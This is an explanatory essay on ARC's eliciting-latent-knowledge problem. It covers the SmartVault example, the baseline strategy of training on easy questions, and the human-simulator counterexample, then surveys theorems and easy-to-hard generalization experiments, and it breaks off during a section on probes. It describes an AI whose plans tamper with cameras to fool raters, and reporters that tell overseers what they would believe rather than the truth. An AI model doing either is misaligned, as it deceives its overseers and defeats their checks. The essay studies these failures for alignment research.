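# Training on easy questions and hoping for honesty on hard ones: the ELK baseline and the human-simulator counterexample

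## The baseline strategy and the hope behind it

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. It concerns models that have worked out more about the world than their ordinary outputs show. For instance, to predict a camera's footage accurately, a model may have to work out that somebody will tamper with the camera, even though the footage won't show the tampering. Such facts are the model's latent knowledge, and a solution to ELK would train the model to report them when people ask.

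*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out the problem and the example that most later discussion uses. It was written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an organisation that researches the theory of alignment. The report starts with the strategy that most people would try first, which it calls the baseline. This is to train the model on questions that humans can answer reliably, and hope that it also gives honest answers to questions that humans cannot. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on how the model generalizes, meaning how it behaves on inputs unlike those in its training data.

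### The SmartVault

The example is a deliberate caricature. The SmartVault is a building that protects a diamond with a vast number of sensors and actuators (devices that act on the building, such as locks). Used in the right combination, they can stop even very sophisticated robberies. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate all the actuators, so the owner builds an AI to do it.

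The core of that AI is the predictor, which takes in the camera's footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the SmartVault carries those actions out. Humans judge whether the forecast footage looks good, which they can do even when the actions are far too complicated to follow. Another model learns to imitate their judgments. The AI then searches through many candidate sequences, and the SmartVault executes the one whose forecast footage gets the best rating. The search can be brute force in this example. A practical system would use learned shortcuts, but Christiano and colleagues think these would leave the basic picture unchanged.

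The rating depends only on footage. *Conditioning predictive models*, a later work on language models as predictors, describes a thief who steals the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera. If the screen shows a convincing diamond, the forecast looks just like the forecast for a plan that keeps the diamond safe, so the two plans get the same rating. In Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021), which contains a forerunner of the SmartVault with cameras, predicted videos and human ratings, the staged version of events looks better to the raters than any future the system could really bring about, so the search selects it. A strong search over plans, scored by how they look, is enough to produce this result, even if the AI doesn't want to deceive anybody.

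More cameras would help, and ARC favours adding them but does not rely on them. Sufficiently complex plans might defeat any fixed set of sensors, and it seems dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it. Sending a person to inspect the vault and write a report has the same weakness, because the inspector is just another sensor. In the worst case, the SmartVault incapacitates the inspector and writes the report itself. People could also refuse to build systems that choose incomprehensible plans by their predicted results, but if such systems work very well, somebody will have a strong incentive to build one.

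### What the predictor knows, and what the reporter is for

ARC's approach starts from the fact that the predictor forecast the footage correctly, even though the screen kept the camera from showing what was happening in the room. A predictor that had missed the screen would have wrongly forecast an empty pedestal. So something inside the predictor must represent the tampering, or at least vary with it, and must affect the forecast.

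This is roughly all that "knows" means here, and it leaves aside whether the predictor has beliefs in any richer sense. Christiano and colleagues offer no formal definition and do not expect one until somebody solves the problem, but they list signs that together make a strong case that a model knows a fact. The central sign is that some feature of the model's computation robustly tracks the fact, and that this tracking lowers the model's loss. Training adjusts the model to reduce its loss, which measures how far its outputs are from the right ones.

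To get at this knowledge, ARC adds a reporter. We can picture the predictor as first working out what is happening and then turning that into video. The reporter is a second output head that shares the first stage and answers questions in human language. If asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, an honest reporter would answer "no" for the plan with the screen. The evaluators could then reject plans that fool the camera, even without understanding how the theft works.

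ARC requires the reporter to answer only questions whose right answer would be clear to anyone who understood the situation, which looks easier than getting the AI to tell us everything. Swapping the diamond for a fake and taking the original is clearly robbery. Replacing its carbon atoms one at a time over many years is a borderline case, so the reporter can struggle with it without failing by ARC's standard. The model with a reporter must also predict about as well as the model without one, run in similar time, and need a similar amount of computation to train. If an honest system performed much worse or needed much more computation, people would be tempted to use a dishonest one.

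### The baseline's training set

The reporter starts out unable to answer anything, so it needs training examples, each with a situation, a question about it and the correct answer. Ideally these would include the situations that matter most, where a powerful search has found a plan that nobody can understand. But human evaluators would often get the answers wrong in those situations, and wrong labels would train the reporter to give wrong answers.

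The baseline therefore leaves such situations out. ARC suggests letting a weak AI operate the actuators, with plans simple enough that humans can understand everything that happens from the video and the list of actions alone. Humans then answer questions about these episodes, and their answers become the reporter's training data. The weak AI may sometimes try to tamper with the sensors, but only in ways that are extremely obvious to the evaluators. The training set can therefore include examples in which the camera is misleading and the humans correctly report this, but it contains no examples of tampering that would fool a person.

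The predictor's training isn't limited by human judgment, because it learns from what the camera went on to record. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" notes that the predictor may have to train on more and more sophisticated plans to forecast their results. It can therefore learn about situations for which the reporter has no labels, and the baseline needs the reporter to answer honestly in those situations too.

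In this setting, a question is easy if humans can answer it reliably and hard if they can't. The same question, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", can be easy after a clumsy break-in and hard after a brilliant one. A hard question isn't necessarily hard for the AI, because on the questions ARC cares about, the predictor has already worked out what happened.

This is also why the strategy seemed "prima facie plausible" to Christiano and colleagues. The predictor must build an understanding of the situation anyway, and the most natural way to answer questions may be to translate that understanding into human language. They call a reporter that does this the direct translator. A reporter that learned to translate on easy questions could keep doing so on hard ones, because it would be reading the same kind of internal state.

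Training data alone cannot guarantee this, because any finite set of examples fits endlessly many rules. One such rule is to answer correctly except when the year is 2022, and then to say "banana". Christiano and colleagues set such rules aside on the grounds that ordinary regularization (techniques that steer training away from needlessly contrived rules) would prevent them. But the baseline works only if training also settles on translation over every other sensible rule that fits the easy questions equally well.

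### Optimism about generalization

Christiano described the idea before the SmartVault, earlier in 2021, in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, calling it the naive training strategy and noting that it was not novel. In this broader setting, developers train one AI both to do a job, such as making money, and to answer a wide range of questions about the world. They train the question answering on questions that humans can answer reliably. If the AI then buys a stock because it expects a merger, it should mention the merger when asked. If it expects the merger because it has inferred that executives of the two companies have been talking for a month, it should mention the talks as well. Christiano wants whatever the AI knows and uses for the job to be available when it answers questions, but does not ask it to explain its decisions.

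The post distinguishes two policies, or rules for answering, that such training might produce. The intended policy answers honestly to the best of the AI's ability. The instrumental policy answers well only because good answers lead to a low loss, so it can answer badly when they don't. ARC later named one version of this policy, which predicts what a human would answer, the human simulator. Christiano had traditionally avoided the naive strategy because he feared it would produce the instrumental policy, but he had come to think that a working method might have more in common with the naive strategy than expected.

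Christiano also drew on seven years of conversations with machine-learning researchers. His impression was that a large fraction of those optimistic about alignment expect to find some strategy that gets smart enough models to generalize in the intended way. Rohin Shah, who worked at the AI company DeepMind, summarized the post in the Alignment Newsletter that July and also thought the view was common in the field. He explained the intuition that "answer as well as you can" feels like a much simpler way to produce correct answers than modelling a human and repeating what the human would say.

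These are two people's impressions, and neither rests on a survey. The optimists Christiano describes expect *some* strategy to work, not necessarily training on easy questions alone. The ELK report lists the baseline's success as one way ELK might turn out to be easy, alongside the success of some other practical method. It also describes a second group of optimists, who hope to get by with weaker AIs whose work humans can still check. Even so, if much of the field's confidence depends on some kind of honest generalization, it makes sense to look for problems in the simplest strategy that relies on it. Christiano gave this as a reason for studying that strategy, and soon afterwards proposed experiments with language models to test it.

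### One plausible failure is enough

ARC judged the baseline by an unusually strict standard. In *My research methodology*, Christiano rules out an alignment method as soon as there is any plausible story in which it goes badly wrong, however unlikely that story is. The bar for plausibility is low, but Christiano rejected the first version of one of his own stories because it required a computer to simulate, in full physical detail, a world that contained that same computer.

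The ELK report turns this into a game for two players. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a test case, a possible way for the predictor and the humans to work. The builder says what the reporter should do in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead. The builder can object that the case is incoherent or that training would find the good reporter. If the objection fails, the builder needs a new strategy. To win, the breaker must show that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong.

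The Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses this strict standard because it worries that a method which works on AI of roughly human ability could fail soon after AI passes that point, with little warning and little time to find another. The standard is also practical, since thinking up one failure on paper takes far less time than running an experiment. But it doesn't measure how often a failure would occur. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a call for solutions, acknowledges this, describing ELK as unsolved in the worst case and adding that such situations "may or may not come up in practice". Christiano put the chance that no big theoretical insight is coming, and that only empirical work matters, at perhaps 50%.

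The breaker tests the baseline against a predictor that reasons with a Bayes net (Bayesian network). This is a graph in which each node stands for something that could turn out one way or another, such as whether the diamond is in the room. An arrow from one node to another means that the second depends directly on the first. Each node has probabilities for its values given the values of the nodes that point to it, and together these determine the probability of every complete combination of values. Inference means setting some nodes to known values and working out how likely the values of the others then are.

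A toy version with invented numbers shows where latent knowledge sits in such a net. Say that a certain action sequence gives a thief a 90% chance of getting in. A thief who gets in always takes the diamond and always puts up a screen with a picture of it, and the camera shows a diamond 99% of the time when either the diamond or the picture is in front of it. The forecast for the video is then

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.99,

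exactly what it would be for a perfectly safe plan. The node for "diamond in the room", meanwhile, stands at 0.1. Remove the screen from the net, so that a successful theft leaves an empty pedestal on camera, and the forecast drops to 0.1 × 0.99, or about 10%, which would be badly wrong. The net needs the screen to predict the video, and the video reveals neither the screen nor the theft.

ARC's imagined predictor does this on a huge scale, with nodes for anything from the diamond's location to the voltage on a wire. It sets the nodes for the first part of the video and for the actions, infers the rest, and outputs only the second part of the video. In the test case, the humans also use a Bayes net, but a different one. They infer what happened from the video and the actions, then read off the answer to a question. The direct translator uses the values in the predictor's net to work out what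 the values in the human's net should be. *ARC's first technical report*, ARC's announcement of the report, calls this mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's the core difficulty.

Christiano and colleagues agree that any real predictor would be a mess of heuristics and special cases rather than a tidy Bayes net. But they think some of its reasoning would probably still resemble inference in a Bayes net, and that it would be strange for a good training method to fail on the clean case and succeed on the messy one. This argument is reasonable, though it rests on intuition. They also accept that messiness could change the model size at which a method fails. As a caricature, a method that works on Bayes nets of up to a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) might keep working on a realistic, messy model until it reached a trillion. Experiments on smaller models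 would then correctly show the method succeeding.

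## The human simulator and the theoretical case against the baseline

The baseline's training labels come from people who look at a video and a list of actions, then write down what they think happened. A reporter can match these labels either by reporting what the predictor inferred or by computing what a person would write. In ARC's counterexample to the baseline, the breaker proposes a reporter that does the second.

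### Two reporters with the same training score

The nodes of the predictor's Bayes net may not correspond to those of the human's. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the diamond's location. The human net might have a single node for it, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might instead have a node for every point in space, recording what is there. Translation is then easy, because one can search the points for the diamond and set the human node to whichever value covers those coordinates.

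The direct translator contains a rule like this for every human concept. If a screen hides an empty pedestal, the predictor's nodes for the pedestal represent it as empty, so the translator answers that the diamond is gone.

The human simulator takes much less from the predictor than the translator does. It takes only the first part of the video, the actions, and the forecast for the rest of the video, then runs the human's own inference on these. Its answer is therefore what a person would believe from that evidence, even when the translator would give a different answer that the person should believe. If the screen is convincing, the forecast shows a diamond, so a person would conclude that the diamond is safe, and the simulator answers that it is.

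An honest reporter and a human simulator give the same answers on the baseline's training set, because the developers chose scenes in which people can tell what happened. Training compares reporters by their loss, and these two have the same loss. Adding more scenes of the same kind doesn't help, since both reporters get those right.

In an invented example, developers train a reporter on 1,000 scenes, and the predictor has correctly worked out what happened in all of them. Every label is correct in one version, while in another the labellers make 10 predictable errors, perhaps because they always mistake a certain reflection for the diamond. The SmartVault is then used on 1,000 new scenes, 50 of which contain thefts that nobody could detect from the video and the actions.

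| Invented example | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|
| Training, all labels correct: answers that match the label | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Training, 10 predictable errors: answers that match the label | 1,000 | 990 |
| In use, 50 undetectable thefts: answers that are true | 950 | 1,000 |

Human raters would agree with the simulator on all 1,000 new scenes, including the 50 it gets wrong, and would mark the translator wrong on those 50. The 5% failure rate may also understate the danger. If the ratings rely on the human simulator, the SmartVault's search can still select a plan that fools people, leaving the owner no better off than with the camera alone.

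### Errors in the labels

If the labels contain 10 predictable errors, the simulator fits them better than an honest reporter does. Christiano and colleagues note that some writers consider this the main obstacle to honest reporting, and that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expected it to prevent honest reporting by sufficiently powerful AI, but they themselves think the problem is more tractable. Developers could penalize an answer only when it is clearly worse than some alternative, so the reporter would gain nothing by copying people's arbitrary choices. They could train an AI critic to point out how a label might be wrong, and drop the scenes that people then find doubtful. They could also look for the few training examples with an unusually large effect on the reporter and recheck them.

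The acceptable error rate depends partly on how many labels are needed to train the reporter. If 10,000 are enough, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 will probably leave no errors. With a billion labels, the rate would have to be around one in a billion. A few errors might also be harmless if training already favoured the translator for some other reason. ARC therefore mostly assumes perfect labels and asks what could make training favour the translator when the human simulator fits those labels equally well.

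### Better data and a better simulator

The obvious remedy is to add scenes that fool the observers but that someone else can label correctly. ARC first considers letting a trusted person operate the SmartVault, try to trick the people watching, and then label the scenes. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one that an observer doesn't consider. A reporter that simulates this observer now gets the label wrong, but a reporter that simulates a person who checks all hundred gets it right. That second reporter still misses an attack that relies on physics no human knows. ARC then imagines AI assistants that honestly teach the operator as much as they can. The operator can then label more scenes, but teaching people everything the predictor has learned might take far more computation than training the predictor did. With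 a realistic amount of computation, the reporter could match every label by simulating the best-informed human that the assistants can produce, and still fail on whatever that human would miss.

A more speculative idea is to search directly for the Bayes net that would let humans make the best predictions, and have them adopt it. ARC worries about ontology mismatch, where the basic concepts an AI uses to describe the world don't match ours. The best net for predicting video may have no node for "diamond" or "robber", so people who adopted it could predict the footage very well and still not know how to label the theft. The standard example is an AI that thinks in atoms while people think in solid objects. Christiano and colleagues consider such a clean mismatch unlikely and worry more about messy ones, in which people wouldn't recognise the AI's concepts as concepts at all.

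### Penalties on complexity and computation

If better labels can't separate the two reporters, perhaps their inner workings can. Developers can train the reporter to minimize

errors on labelled questions + λ × penalty,

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. Since the two reporters make equally few errors, the one with the smaller penalty wins.

A penalty on complexity looks promising because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human thinking, including how our concepts relate and how we draw conclusions from them. The translator only has to specify what each concept corresponds to in the predictor. This fits Rohin Shah's intuition that answering as well as you can is simpler than modelling a human.

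ARC answers that the translator's complexity can keep rising as developers build bigger predictors, with no obvious upper limit, while the simulator's stays the same because it depends on the human's net. Christiano and colleagues make this precise in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor tracks individual cells. The humans see only the total number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they think in terms of larger objects that move and collide. To recognise an object, the translator must store its exact pattern of cells, so its description grows in proportion to the number of cells, faster than the human's rules for how objects behave. Once the objects are big enough, the simulator can be the simpler reporter.

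This shows that a preference for simplicity can favour the wrong reporter, but only if the objects are large enough. ARC concedes that its own similar example, which puts many layers of physics between the AI's concepts and ours, isn't particularly realistic. It adds that existing neural networks already look complex enough inside to make translation complicated. The simulator might also add less complexity than the comparison assumes, because a predictor that forecasts scenes with people in them probably contains a model of people that the reporter could reuse.

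A penalty on computation time favors the translator for a different reason. The simulator must run inference through the human's net to answer even one question, whereas the translator can look up results that the predictor has already computed. The lookup can also become slow if the predictor's net has, for example, ten trillion nodes. But good inference can be extremely hard, so the simulator's running time can grow even though its complexity stays fixed. The time saved by reusing the predictor's work could therefore keep growing as AI improves.

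For this to help, the training questions must be hard enough that the simulator has to do a lot of inference to get them right. ARC's counterexample is a training set whose questions are too easy for that. Adding extremely hard problems doesn't automatically fix this, because both reporters may fail on a question that depends on, for instance, decoding an encrypted message, and then the translator gains no advantage. Christiano and colleagues still write that this counterexample "offers much more hope" than the earlier ones, because they could not rule out a cleverly designed training set that makes honest translation the way to answer that takes the least computation.

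"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalizing the reporter for the parts of the predictor's computation that it relies on. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the diamond is gone, while the simulator seems to need the finished video. But a robber might first rig the camera to show a safe diamond permanently, and then steal the real one only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people will believe the diamond is safe, even though it is still uncertain whether the robber will steal it. A reporter that answers as soon as it can determine either the truth or what people will believe can therefore answer earlier than an honest one, and it will report that the diamond is safe.

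Later writing on speed penalties raised further difficulties. According to *Musings on the Speed Prior*, beating the human simulator isn't enough, because the translator must also score better than every other way of producing the answers. A strong enough time penalty favors a lookup table that has memorized the training set. Developers would therefore need to reward simplicity as well, and ARC's argument about growing complexity would then apply again. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* argues that whether reusing the predictor's work is always faster depends on exactly what the penalty measures, such as the depth of a circuit (the longest chain of steps that must run one after another). Given these objections, whether a time penalty would work as ARC hoped remains an open research question.

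### Rewarding answers that vary

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited proposals for solving ELK. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. One group of proposals starts from two situations with identical footage. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other somebody has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. The human simulator must answer the same way in both, because it receives the same video and actions, while the translator's answers differ. These proposals therefore suggest rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, or respond more to changes in the predictor's internal state.

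The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a random seed, the arbitrary number from which a computer generates random choices. It works out which stories a person would find consistent with the video and how likely each would seem, then uses the seed to pick one. If a person would see a 2% chance of hidden tampering, the reporter announces tampering in about 2% of such scenes, regardless of which ones contain it. Its answers vary with the predictor's state but reveal nothing about the diamond. In the training scenes, people are nearly certain what happened, so choosing at random barely increases the reporter's training loss.

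If simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating, so is simulating a human with a random choice added. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had already made that assumption in its earlier counterexamples, so it gave the best of these proposals honourable mentions rather than prizes.

Other entrants suggested training on judgments from a series of increasingly careful evaluators, in the hope that the model would extrapolate to the truth. ARC objected that the model might instead learn to imitate an evaluator who was better than any in the training data but still fallible. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries a similar approach with language models. It conditions the model on a range of oversight quality during training, then tries to elicit what an ideal evaluator would say. Labelling each judgment with the evaluator's level would make it harder for the model to imitate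 a fallible evaluator. But the model might then learn only how the training data varied with the label, and behave badly when given a level that no real evaluator could have.

### From counterexample to theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the informal argument into theorems. They use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and its reward. In the ELK setting, the agent is the reporter, which observes some variables, receives a question about another variable *Y*, and gives an answer *D*. The answer is honest if it is the value of *Y* that the agent considers most likely. Honesty therefore differs from truthfulness, since a referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken call and repeats it is honest but wrong.

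An evaluator, which may or may not be a person, forms its own best guess *E* about the answer. The training reward is

1 if *D* = *E*, and 0 otherwise.

An evaluation simulator is an agent that answers with the evaluator's best guess. This concept extends the human simulator to any source of feedback, such as an automated checker.

Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators that make learnable mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the most likely value of *E* differs from the most likely value of *Y*, so the agent can tell that the evaluator will probably get the question wrong. The theorem also assumes that the agent is robustly capable, meaning it earns the highest possible expected reward in every training situation. Because the agent is rewarded for matching *E*, in these cases it must give the wrong answer it expects from the evaluator. Every robustly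 capable agent is therefore an evaluation simulator.

The 10 mislabelled reflections in the invented example are learnable mistakes. If the 10 errors had instead fallen on random scenes, with no pattern to predict which ones, the most likely label in every scene would still be the true one. An honest agent would then earn as much expected reward as any other.

The conclusion of Theorem 5.1 is strong because the theorem requires the translator to be robustly capable, which is a strict condition. A translator that matches 990 of 1,000 labels doesn't meet it, though that accuracy might satisfy its developers. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a training run that stops short of the optimum will produce a human simulator. Researchers have to measure how closely real models copy their supervisors' errors.

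Theorem 5.2 is closer to ARC's main argument because it assumes the evaluator is right throughout training and wrong only in some situations outside it. Friedl and colleagues describe an AI that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. Every label in training is correct, but the AI later meets code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. "Say what is most likely true" and "say what the engineer would say" earn the same reward in training but lead to different answers on the subtle bugs. An agent whose goal is to match the engineer, and which does so perfectly everywhere, is therefore also a perfect agent in training. If the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may produce this one.

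Indifference here means that, for all the developers know, training could output any of these agents. The theorem depends mostly on this assumption. If training might produce any agent with a perfect score, we only need to show that a simulator can have a perfect score, which is the equal-loss argument again. The formal version makes the conditions exact, but it gives no new reason to expect indifference. Gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network step by step to reduce its loss, may well favour some solutions over others that score equally well, which could help the translator or the simulator. Penalties on complexity or time are meant to end the indifference by taking into account how an agent works as well as what it answers. The impossibility in the title is only that feedback on behaviour alone cannot *guarantee* an honest agent.

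Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent's model contains the same variables as the real environment and that every question refers clearly to one of them, which rules out ontology mismatch. The simulator is therefore possible even when an AI and its developers divide up the world in the same way, so removing the mismatch would not be enough to secure honesty. The theorems don't establish how much a mismatch would add to the danger. Without shared variables, even defining an honest answer is hard, because the question may be about something with no counterpart in the agent's model.

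Neither ARC's counterexample nor the theorems give a probability for the failure. Christiano and colleagues write that it is "not obvious" which reporter gradient descent would find, and under their worst-case standard that doubt is enough to reject the baseline. In practice, they thought it plausible that a combination of many reporters, trained with varied data and penalties, would work in straightforward cases, though they expected it to break down for large models that learn or plan on their own. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution to ELK exists at perhaps 50%. The equal-loss argument shows that a reporter can get a perfect training score and still answer hard questions dishonestly. How often training would produce such a reporter depends on two things the theory does not determine: how hard translation is in real models and which solutions gradient descent tends to find.

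## Experiments that train on easy questions and test on hard ones

In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021), published a few months before the ELK report, Christiano proposed a way to study honest generalization with ordinary language models. In the proposed experiment, a model like GPT-3 has learned to predict both English and French text, but without a large set of translations. Developers then fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller set of examples) to answer English questions about the grammar of French sentences, the literal meaning of their words, and the speaker's tone. The developers supply correct answers only for grammar and meaning, and bilingual speakers afterwards grade the model's answers about tone.

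Tone affects which words come next, so a model that predicts French well must have learned something about tone. If it still answers questions about tone badly, its answers don't reflect what it has learned. To measure this failure fairly, Christiano suggests comparing two models on the same questions about tone, one trained with questions of that kind and one trained without them.

Christiano guessed that training on two categories and hoping it would carry over to the third wouldn't work by itself. He thought it was more likely to work if people also penalized answers about tone that were obviously of the wrong kind, which they could do without knowing the right answer. He put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%. A failure wouldn't necessarily confirm the fear that models learn to tell people what they want to hear, because he expected models like GPT-3 to fail for more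 mundane reasons first.

A success could also be misleading. Language models are first pretrained on a huge body of text, which includes many correct explanations of French sentences and few convincing but wrong ones. Fine-tuning might therefore succeed by steering the model towards a familiar kind of text. That wouldn't help on questions that no human can answer, because nobody has written the answers down. Christiano thought a cleaner test would use something like an AI that plays StarCraft and explains its games without ever having read about StarCraft. Nearly all the later experiments used language models pretrained on human text, so this worry applies to them.

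### School science and competition mathematics

The best-known positive result comes from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. Their main model was Llama-2-70B, which they tested on school science, high-school and college science and mathematics, trivia that requires several facts, and arithmetic word problems. They defined difficulty in seven ways, including school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. In the arithmetic set, easy problems took two or three steps and hard ones took six to eleven.

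They compared three versions of the model on hard questions: one with no training examples, one with easy examples and one with hard examples. Their measure is

(accuracy with easy examples − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with hard examples − accuracy with none).

Suppose a model scores 60% with no examples, 68% with easy ones and 70% with hard ones. The easy examples have then recovered 80% of the gap between no examples and hard ones. In the experiments, the figure was usually between 70% and 100%. This held for several training methods, including one that only puts eight or ten solved examples in the prompt.

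Ten examples can't teach a model college physics, so the knowledge must already have been there. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples draw it out in a way that hardly depends on difficulty, perhaps by getting the model to rely on an internal representation of truth. This is close to what the baseline needs. But the measure doesn't show how often the model was right. A model that gets half the hard questions wrong scores 100% if it would have got just as many wrong with hard examples. The measure uses the accuracy reached with hard examples as a stand-in for the model's knowledge, and that accuracy may be too low.

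The result also weakened as the difference in difficulty grew. On college questions, prompts with eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap, and prompts with third-grade examples recovered 57%. Even 57% is a lot for third-grade science, but ELK requires generalization across a much larger difference in difficulty.

Training on easy questions can even produce better results on hard questions than training on hard ones, because hard questions are more expensive to label and people make more mistakes on them. In one test on high-school and college questions, easy data worked better when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. A developer might therefore prefer the baseline's training set even when some hard labels are available.

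In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) used MATH, a set of competition problems with five official difficulty levels. They treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. They trained generators to write solutions and evaluators to judge whether a solution, or each step in it, is correct. Generators trained on easy problems nearly matched those trained on all levels. On a test containing all five levels, the larger gap between the 34-billion-parameter models was 32.2% for training on easy problems against 35.4% for training on all levels.

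The evaluators generalized better to hard problems. Sun and colleagues had a generator write many solutions to each problem and counted the final answers as votes, weighting each vote by the evaluator's score. This beat an unweighted vote, and the gain was larger on hard problems than on easy ones, even though the evaluator had trained only on easy problems. They then used such evaluators to provide the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce higher-reward outputs more often. The table gives the accuracy of their 7-billion-parameter models.

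| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions, levels 1–3 | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning with the easy-trained evaluator | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| Worked solutions, all levels | 51.7% | 13.7% | 31.4% |

Most of the overall gain came from easy problems. On levels 4 and 5, the reinforcement learning added 1.1 percentage points, about three problems out of roughly 260. With another set of worked solutions, accuracy on hard problems rose from 12.2% to 14.9%. Choosing among many attempts helped more in programming. A 34-billion-parameter model fully solved 3.3% of interview-level problems, and 10.7% when an evaluator trained on introductory exercises picked the best of 16 programs.

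The evaluator is the better analogue of ARC's reporter, which has to recognise whether the diamond is safe but doesn't have to work out how to protect it. It is therefore mildly encouraging for the baseline that evaluators transfer better.

### Finer measures of difficulty

These results date from a time when MATH was hard for the best open models, and later work complicates them. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, argue that earlier researchers may have overestimated the transfer because they relied on human ideas of difficulty. They instead collected the answers of more than 4,000 language models to each of six sets of questions, and estimated difficulty with a formula from educational testing. A model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

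1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The fitting procedure finds the abilities and difficulties that best explain all the right and wrong answers. The resulting difficulties were only weakly related to the human measures. The number of reasoning steps, for example, had a correlation of 0.49 with estimated difficulty in one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 in another.

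Kordi and colleagues then sorted each set into ten equal bins from easiest to hardest, fine-tuned a model on a single bin and tested it on the other nine. They used seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. Fine-tuning helped most on bins of similar difficulty, and the benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. A model trained on the easiest bin of a broad set of academic questions did well on the neighbouring bins, but its performance fell quickly from the middle of the range onwards. When the gap was large, fine-tuning sometimes made a model less accurate.

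This seriously challenges the claim that easy data is generally enough, but it is less directly relevant to ELK, where the hard questions are hard for humans and not for the model. Most of 4,000 models may get a question wrong because they don't know the answer, in which case they have no latent knowledge to report. Human measures of difficulty have the opposite weakness, because a question that people find hard may be no harder for the model than the ones it trained on. The cases where accuracy fell below its starting point are the most troubling for the baseline, because the model could answer some of those questions before it was trained on easy ones.

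The training method may explain part of the disagreement. Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that Qwen models trained on simpler instances of a task improved on more complex ones with every method tried except plain supervised fine-tuning, and that reinforcement learning worked best. When the procedure stayed the same but its representation changed, almost none of the improvement carried over, and performance sometimes fell.

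Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026), in *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, also used reinforcement learning, on Qwen models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. They compared training on MATH levels 1 to 3 with training on all five levels:

| Model size | Trained on levels 1–3 | Trained on levels 1–5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 21.5% | 18.7% |
| 1.5 billion | 38.4% | 36.6% |
| 3 billion | 46.9% | 47.0% |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model did better even on level 5 when it had never trained on levels 4 and 5 (14.9% against 12.5%). Yadav and colleagues suggest this is because the method rewards a model for answers that beat its own average, and small models solve hard problems so rarely that these provide mostly noise. They expect the trend to reverse in models above 70 billion parameters. The models here could learn little from hard data, which isn't the situation ARC worries about.

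### When the truth competes with another answer

In all these experiments, the true answer is also the answer a knowledgeable person would give. Researchers need questions on which these two answers differ to tell honest reporting from its imitations.

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, built 69 pairs of training and test sets and trained reward models to pick which of two responses better follows an instruction. Their main model, LLaMA-30B, generalized well at first. After training on easy visual puzzles, it reached 75% accuracy on much harder ones (50% is chance), and after training on Python programming, it reached 84% on US history questions.

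The same kind of model did much worse on tests that separated following instructions from things that usually accompany it. When instructions mentioned a $100 reward for disobeying, the reward model preferred blatantly disobedient responses. It also preferred accurate answers when the instruction explicitly asked for inaccurate ones, and common human misconceptions over the truth. Larger models generalized better across the ordinary changes of topic and difficulty, but on average they did no better on these tests.

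Clymer and colleagues compared the reward model with a simple rule that picks the response to which the original language model assigns the higher probability as text. The reward model agreed with this rule on 70% of test examples, more often than it picked the correct response (66%). They suggest, on what they call weak evidence, that fine-tuning leads models to rely on features that are common in pretraining text.

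The model seems to judge what somebody on the internet would probably write rather than predict what its own labellers would say, so it isn't quite ARC's human simulator. The consequence for the baseline is similar, because correct labels on ordinary questions didn't determine what the model would do when the truth differed from familiar text. The researchers designed these tests to expose such failures, so the results don't give a failure rate for ordinary use.

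Some of the most encouraging evidence comes from probes, which are small classifiers trained to recover a fact from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. A probe therefore resembles a simple reporter. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, 2023) fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets, making 96 models. Each answered correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and made a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". In the addition dataset, Bob adds one to the first digit of the sum, so he rejects 31 + 45 = 76 and accepts 31 + 45 = 86.

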